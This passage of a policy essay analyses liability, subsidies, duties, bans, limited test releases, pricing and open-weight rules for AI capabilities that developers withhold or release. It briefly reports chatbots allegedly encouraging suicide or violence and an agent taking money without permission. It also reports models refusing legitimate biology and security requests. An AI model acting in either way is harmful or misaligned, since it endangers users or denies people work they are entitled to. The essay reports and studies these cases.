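The first large group of tort suits against developers of general-purpose AI mostly concerns chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. Unlike cases in which a criminal misuses a model, these suits are about how the model itself behaved. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions in this way, a jury should be able to infer negligence without further proof. Such a rule would deter few useful capabilities, since a chatbot that urges people to kill themselves is of no use to anyone. It could also cover an agent that takes money without permission, a fault similar to the one that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It would not settle what Anthropic should pay if someone used a correct answer about virology to hurt people.

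Recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to adopt and disclose precautions against catastrophic misuse, but they mostly leave victims' claims for damages to existing law. In 2025, the essay series *How Should AI Liability Work?* observed that the protection from liability that American software companies have long had was starting to weaken. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on the US government to clarify who is liable for cyberattacks that involve AI. Until someone does, a developer deciding whether to release a hacking capability has to guess whether its share of the liability will be closer to zero or to 100 per cent.

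Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that tests its model for dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs. If it finds a danger and releases the model anyway, it may also face punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would only partly remove this disincentive, because evidence of fault would still tend to increase the award.

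Negligence gives a developer a legal reason to measure a model's benefits, while strict liability does not. A study showing that a model saved biologists thousands of hours could help its developer defend the release under negligence, but it would be no defence under strict liability, so the developer would have no legal reason to pay for it.

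## Subsidies and mandates for restraint or for access

Damages cannot reward a developer like A, which is too cautious, for releasing its capability, but a government subsidy can. A government can also pay a developer like B, which isn't cautious enough, to withhold a capability, or it can order developers to offer or withhold one.

### The smallest payments that would work

Developer A gives up $40 million in profit by withholding its capability but avoids paying $60 million for harm, so it is $20 million better off withholding. It would release the capability for a payment of more than $20 million conditional on release. Developer B gives up $40 million in profit by withholding and avoids paying $10 million for harm, so it would withhold for a payment of more than $30 million. Society gains $100 million if A releases and $18 million if B withholds.

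The payments are transfers, but the taxes that fund them discourage some useful work and trade. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, paying A costs society $6 million and paying B costs $9 million, so both payments are worthwhile. Paying B remains worthwhile up to an extra cost of 60 cents per dollar, and paying A up to $5.

The payment leaves B about as well off as before, costs taxpayers 30, and gives B's rivals a gain of 35 from the customers who move to them. A levy on the rivals could therefore cover the whole payment. The rivals could not safely arrange this themselves, because paying a competitor to leave the market would probably break competition law.

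### Ways to pay for access

A bare payment of $20 million gets A to release but doesn't reduce the $150 million of harm. Public funding for checking users may do better. Suppose a government spends $15 million on verification that prevents two thirds of the misuse but also blocks a tenth of the legitimate value. A's profit falls to $36 million and its share of the harm to $20 million, so it releases without further payment. Society gains $225 million in value and loses $50 million to harm, $15 million to verification and $4.5 million to the cost of raising the tax. That leaves it $155.5 million better off than if A had withheld, compared with $94 million under the bare payment on the same basis.

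A government can also buy access for people whose work helps others. In the earlier example of 2,000 biologists on a flat subscription, help with biology was worth $400,000 a month to the biologists, but the developer earned nothing extra for providing it. If a government paid the developer $30 a month for each verified biologist, it would spend $60,000 a month, and the developer would have a reason to improve its vetting. The payment would have to exceed what the developer expected to pay for any harm those biologists did.

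Prizes suit a third case, in which nobody knows who can solve the problem. In the invented figures for Fable 5 used earlier, blocking professional biology research cost $594,000 a month. A filter that blocked half as many legitimate requests, and no fewer dangerous ones, would save about $3.6 million a year. A government could reasonably offer up to that amount for each year the filter stayed useful. The government would need to keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't tune their filters to them.

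Britain has come closest to buying access for the public. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint a government text, describes an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is contributing £100 million, or $134 million according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

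The lab differs from the payment to A because the British government isn't paying the developers to release anything. The developers are contributing too, though credits cost them less than their face value, as with Project Glasswing. The lab may produce large spillovers if its staff find a vaccine sooner, but a virologist elsewhere gains access only if the lab takes her on as a partner.

The same funding round includes £70 million for a computer security centre that will use AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The centre could search software that no Glasswing partner would have checked.

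Developers also run their own access schemes. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, for vetted developers and American government partners. OpenAI chooses the participants, so a scientist it turns down has no obvious right to appeal.

### Paying for restraint that would have happened anyway

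A government that pays for restraint has to guess what each developer would have done without the money. Suppose it offers $30 million to each of ten developers, and all ten accept and withhold. If six of them would have withheld anyway, the programme changes four decisions, each worth $18 million to society, for a total benefit of $72 million. Raising the $300 million in tax costs society an extra $90 million, so the net loss is $18 million. The programme avoids a loss only if at least half of the developers would otherwise have released.

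Recent cases suggest that many payments for restraint would be wasted. Withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic nothing, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without payment. Either company could have claimed that it was about to release its model, and an outsider would have struggled to disprove it. A standing offer could also encourage developers to train dangerous capabilities so that governments would pay them not to sell those capabilities.

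Payments for access have the same weakness. A developer that planned to lift its block on biology next month has a reason to wait if it expects a government to pay for the change. Verification has less of this problem because it produces a list of trustworthy users, which is useful whatever the developer had planned.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which want a safer model because they bear some safety costs themselves. Audits and fines raise investment in safety without using public money, but they reduce the profit from adopting AI and may therefore slow adoption. Customers and third parties would then lose some of AI's benefits, and a regulator that looks only at safety spending would miss that loss. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profit, at the taxpayer's expense.

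### Duties to withhold and duties to serve

A duty to withhold would make B choose correctly without a payment, because B would bear the $30 million loss itself. The same duty would only require A to withhold, which A already does by mistake. The June 2026 order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 imposed such a duty.

A duty to serve would correct A's decision, but A would lose $20 million by obeying. It could avoid that loss by never training the capability, so the duty works best for models that already exist. Even then, A could technically obey while charging a price nobody would pay or taking a year to approve each applicant. Governments that made railways and telephone companies serve everyone usually had to regulate their prices as well.

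It would also be harsh to make a developer serve people and then hold it liable for what they do, so a government could combine the duty with partial protection from damages. A now expects to bear 40 per cent of the harm and would release voluntarily if that share fell below about 27 per cent. The protection would shift some of the loss to victims unless a public fund compensated them.

Narrower duties would cost developers less. A government could require them to decide on applications from verified professionals within a fixed time, give reasons for a refusal, and tell users when a weaker model has answered. Developers could still refuse suspicious applicants, but other users who were denied access could look for a substitute sooner.

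### Banning a capability for every seller

A ban on every seller ends business stealing, because no rival can take the lost customers, but it also removes the users' substitutes. The table below uses the same invented market of 100,000 potential users, but with three equal sellers. It assumes that misuse does $3 million of harm a month, a tenth of which stops if one seller withholds and nine tenths if all three do. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a month.

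| | One of three withholds | All three must withhold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profit lost by those who withhold | 625 | 1,875 |
| Lost consumer surplus | 590 | 2,813 |
| Rivals' extra profit | 972 | 0 |
| Social cost | 243 | 4,688 |
| Harm averted | 300 | 2,700 |

A government ban on sales by all three sellers averts nine times as much harm as one seller's restraint, but its social cost is about 19 times as high. In this market, society gains a little from one seller's restraint and loses about $2 million a month from the ban.

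The ban would be worthwhile if misuse did $6 million of harm a month, because it would then avert $5.4 million. A ban can also work where one company's restraint would not. If all the misusers moved to another seller, one company's withdrawal would avert no harm and still have a social cost of $243,000. This is a good argument for common rules on the most dangerous capabilities. But a government that estimated the cost of a general ban from the small social cost of one developer's withdrawal would get a figure far too low.

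### Testing on a limited number of users

A regulator could let a few people use an AI tool first and decide about the rest later. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when this is best. In their model, one developer sells an AI tool to some or all of N identical households over two periods. The tool may harm households that don't use it, and nobody knows how much.

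Let v be what the tool is worth to a user, after any harm to that user, and let h be the harm that one more user is expected to do to each household. Then:

- the developer releases if v ≥ χ × h, using its own estimate of h
- society would release if v ≥ (N + χ) × h, using society's estimate of h

Here χ is 1 if the developer suffers from the tool as much as one household does, and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. The developer therefore ignores nearly all of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer is at least as optimistic about h as society is. (Commey uses χ for a different quantity, a laboratory's share of the total harm.)

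A test on n users in the first period may reveal the true harm. The chance that it does is (n ÷ κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer and α, which is below 1, determines how informative smaller tests are. When immediate release looks too risky, the best number of testers is

n = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Λ is the expected future gain from knowing the result, divided by the expected loss from each tester today, with an adjustment for how much the future counts.

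Suppose there are a million households, a test with 100,000 users is certain to give an answer, and α is 0.5. If society's Λ is 0.1, the best test for society has 25,000 users and a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer. The developer's Λ is higher because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and expects a favourable answer. If the developer's Λ is 0.16, it would test on 64,000 users, 39,000 more than is best for society.

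Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm, which works in this model if everyone agrees about the risk. But suppose a release is worth $20 million and might do $300 million of damage. A regulator that puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent expects the release to cause a net loss of $10 million. A developer that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects a tax of $15 million and releases, even though it would have to pay for all the damage.

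The regulator could charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. That still doesn't produce the right test, because an optimistic developer also overestimates how likely the test is to lead to a profitable release. A correct tax would have to depend on the developer's actual beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulating in two stages. First, the regulator either permits full release or limits the number of testers. It then looks at the results and either approves the tool or withdraws it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer will always sell as many licences as the limit allows. The policy also works when the developer couldn't afford to pay for all the damage.

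They mention in a footnote that the government could achieve the same result by subsidizing developers that chose the right number of testers. The subsidy would have to be large enough to persuade the most optimistic developer, so it would overpay the other developers.

The proposal addresses developers that release too much, but not those that are too cautious. In the model, the developer charges users everything the tool is worth to them and nobody else benefits, so the developer's private cost of withholding equals the social cost. This rules out a developer like A, which is too cautious and captures 16 per cent of the benefit, and a limit on sales would do nothing to make A release.

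Small tests may also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a random sample of 25,000 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release, but Anthropic chose its participants partly because it trusted them. Their use of Mythos Preview could reveal a great deal about how useful it was to defenders, but much less about what criminals would do with it.

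### How the proposal changed

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version that was revised in 2024, reached a weaker conclusion. In its model, the developer also chose how novel to make the tool, and more novel tools were more useful but riskier. Testing and approval led to the right release decision for any given tool, but the developer could still choose to build one that was too risky.

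In principle, the regulator could prevent this by refusing every tool that didn't have the ideal level of novelty. But once a developer had paid to build a different tool, blocking it would hurt society if the tool was beneficial. Developers would expect the regulator to give in, so the threat wouldn't work. The same paper showed that the ideal level of novelty could be higher than the one an unregulated developer would choose, because trying more novel tools is less risky for society when it can test and withdraw them.

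By March 2025, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) had dropped the choice of novelty, and its two-stage policy now achieved the best possible outcome, as it does in the 2026 version. The policy looks better partly because it no longer has to influence that choice. This matters for withheld capabilities because a developer can withhold a capability by never training it, and a regulator that reviews finished models will never see it.

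### Withholding through the price

A developer can also keep people from using a capability by charging too much for it. In *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what a company with a social mission should charge. Restrepo sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, one of the companies whose stated missions prompted the question.

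A company with no close competitor maximises its profit when

(price − running cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε

where ε is how strongly customers react to the price (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent). Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M. Caring about users' welfare lowers M, and caring about workers whose jobs the AI disrupts raises it. If the AI mainly replaces poorer workers, concern about inequality raises M too.

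The paper then repeats the calculation for 525 American occupations, assuming an AI can do each job at half the cost of a human worker. The table shows the markup over running cost that different companies would choose. The second company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for everyone, while the third also cares about inequality and disruption.

| Company's aims | At first | In the long run |
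|---|---:|---:|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs | 15% to 33% | 20% |

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, ε is 3 in the long run, so a company that cut its markup from 50 to 20 per cent would almost double its sales. It would lose about 22 per cent of its profit, and its customers would gain nearly four times what it lost. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company with a lot of market power should mostly avoid using it, except perhaps at the start while workers adjust. They see no reason to go slowly for the sake of jobs when AI creates something new without replacing anyone, such as new proteins for medical laboratories.

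The paper leaves out wider risks to society, so it can't show whether a company should sell help with virology at all. It does suggest that if a company decides to sell a safe capability, the price should be low. A high price is a poor safeguard, since a criminal group may be able to pay more than a PhD student.

### Whether the law counts forgone benefits

Existing AI laws seem to require almost no one to measure what people lose when a developer withholds a capability. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) finds that current policy frameworks cover safety, accountability and risk but mostly leave out fair access. For example, a developer that blocked every biology question would easily meet its duty under New York's RAISE Act to guard against catastrophic misuse.

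Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to take account of how large and how likely the benefits of an AI use are when it considers adding that use to the Act's high-risk list. Developers have no equivalent duty when deciding whether to block a feature. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Act's provisions on fair access are mostly non-binding. For instance, they encourage developers to design for disabled people, but they would not have required OpenAI to restore face descriptions for blind users.

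The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 says that the United States should use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on its economy. But the Act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so a customer can do little if officials skip that step. Even if officials followed the law, it isn't clear that benefits lost by foreign users would count.

The American government has since used less formal methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process becoming "the long-term default". An executive order that June had also set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. In mid-July the administration was still deciding which companies could use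 new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

In August the White House finalised its framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Such a test can show what an attacker would gain from a model, but not what a hospital's security staff would lose by waiting for it. An official who approves customers, like a drug regulator, is blamed more for harm caused by an approval than for harm caused by a delay.

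### The case for open models

Open-weight models can substitute for capabilities that closed developers withhold, and no developer can take them back once they are released. Rules that discourage open-weight models therefore raise the social cost of everything closed developers withhold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also argues that governments should weigh proven risks against benefits when they decide.

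The commentary gives several reasons. Experts disagree widely about the largest risks. Other parties, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons, can also prevent harm. Licensing and liability rules favour closed developers because open developers can't monitor their customers as closed ones can. If open models always lag behind, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for tools they can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

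These benefits are mostly spillovers. A company that gives a model away earns little from it directly, so it loses little by stopping, and it may even gain if users have to subscribe instead. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what would be lost, since the security team relied on an open-weight model after closed ones had refused its requests.

The commentary is less convincing on harm. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws less than a year later. The commentary also concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. In that case, the regulator cannot use the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, in which it takes a harmful tool off the market. Under their model, the regulator should permit an irreversible release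 only if, at the outset, its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

A developer could keep some of the value of testing by first offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights a few months later if nothing alarming happened. Users who need a private copy would have to wait, but the developer could still withdraw the model during the test. AI Frontiers would accept a related compromise, in which developers of the most advanced models get an outside evaluation and document a release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. A government could ask them to document the foreseeable benefits too.
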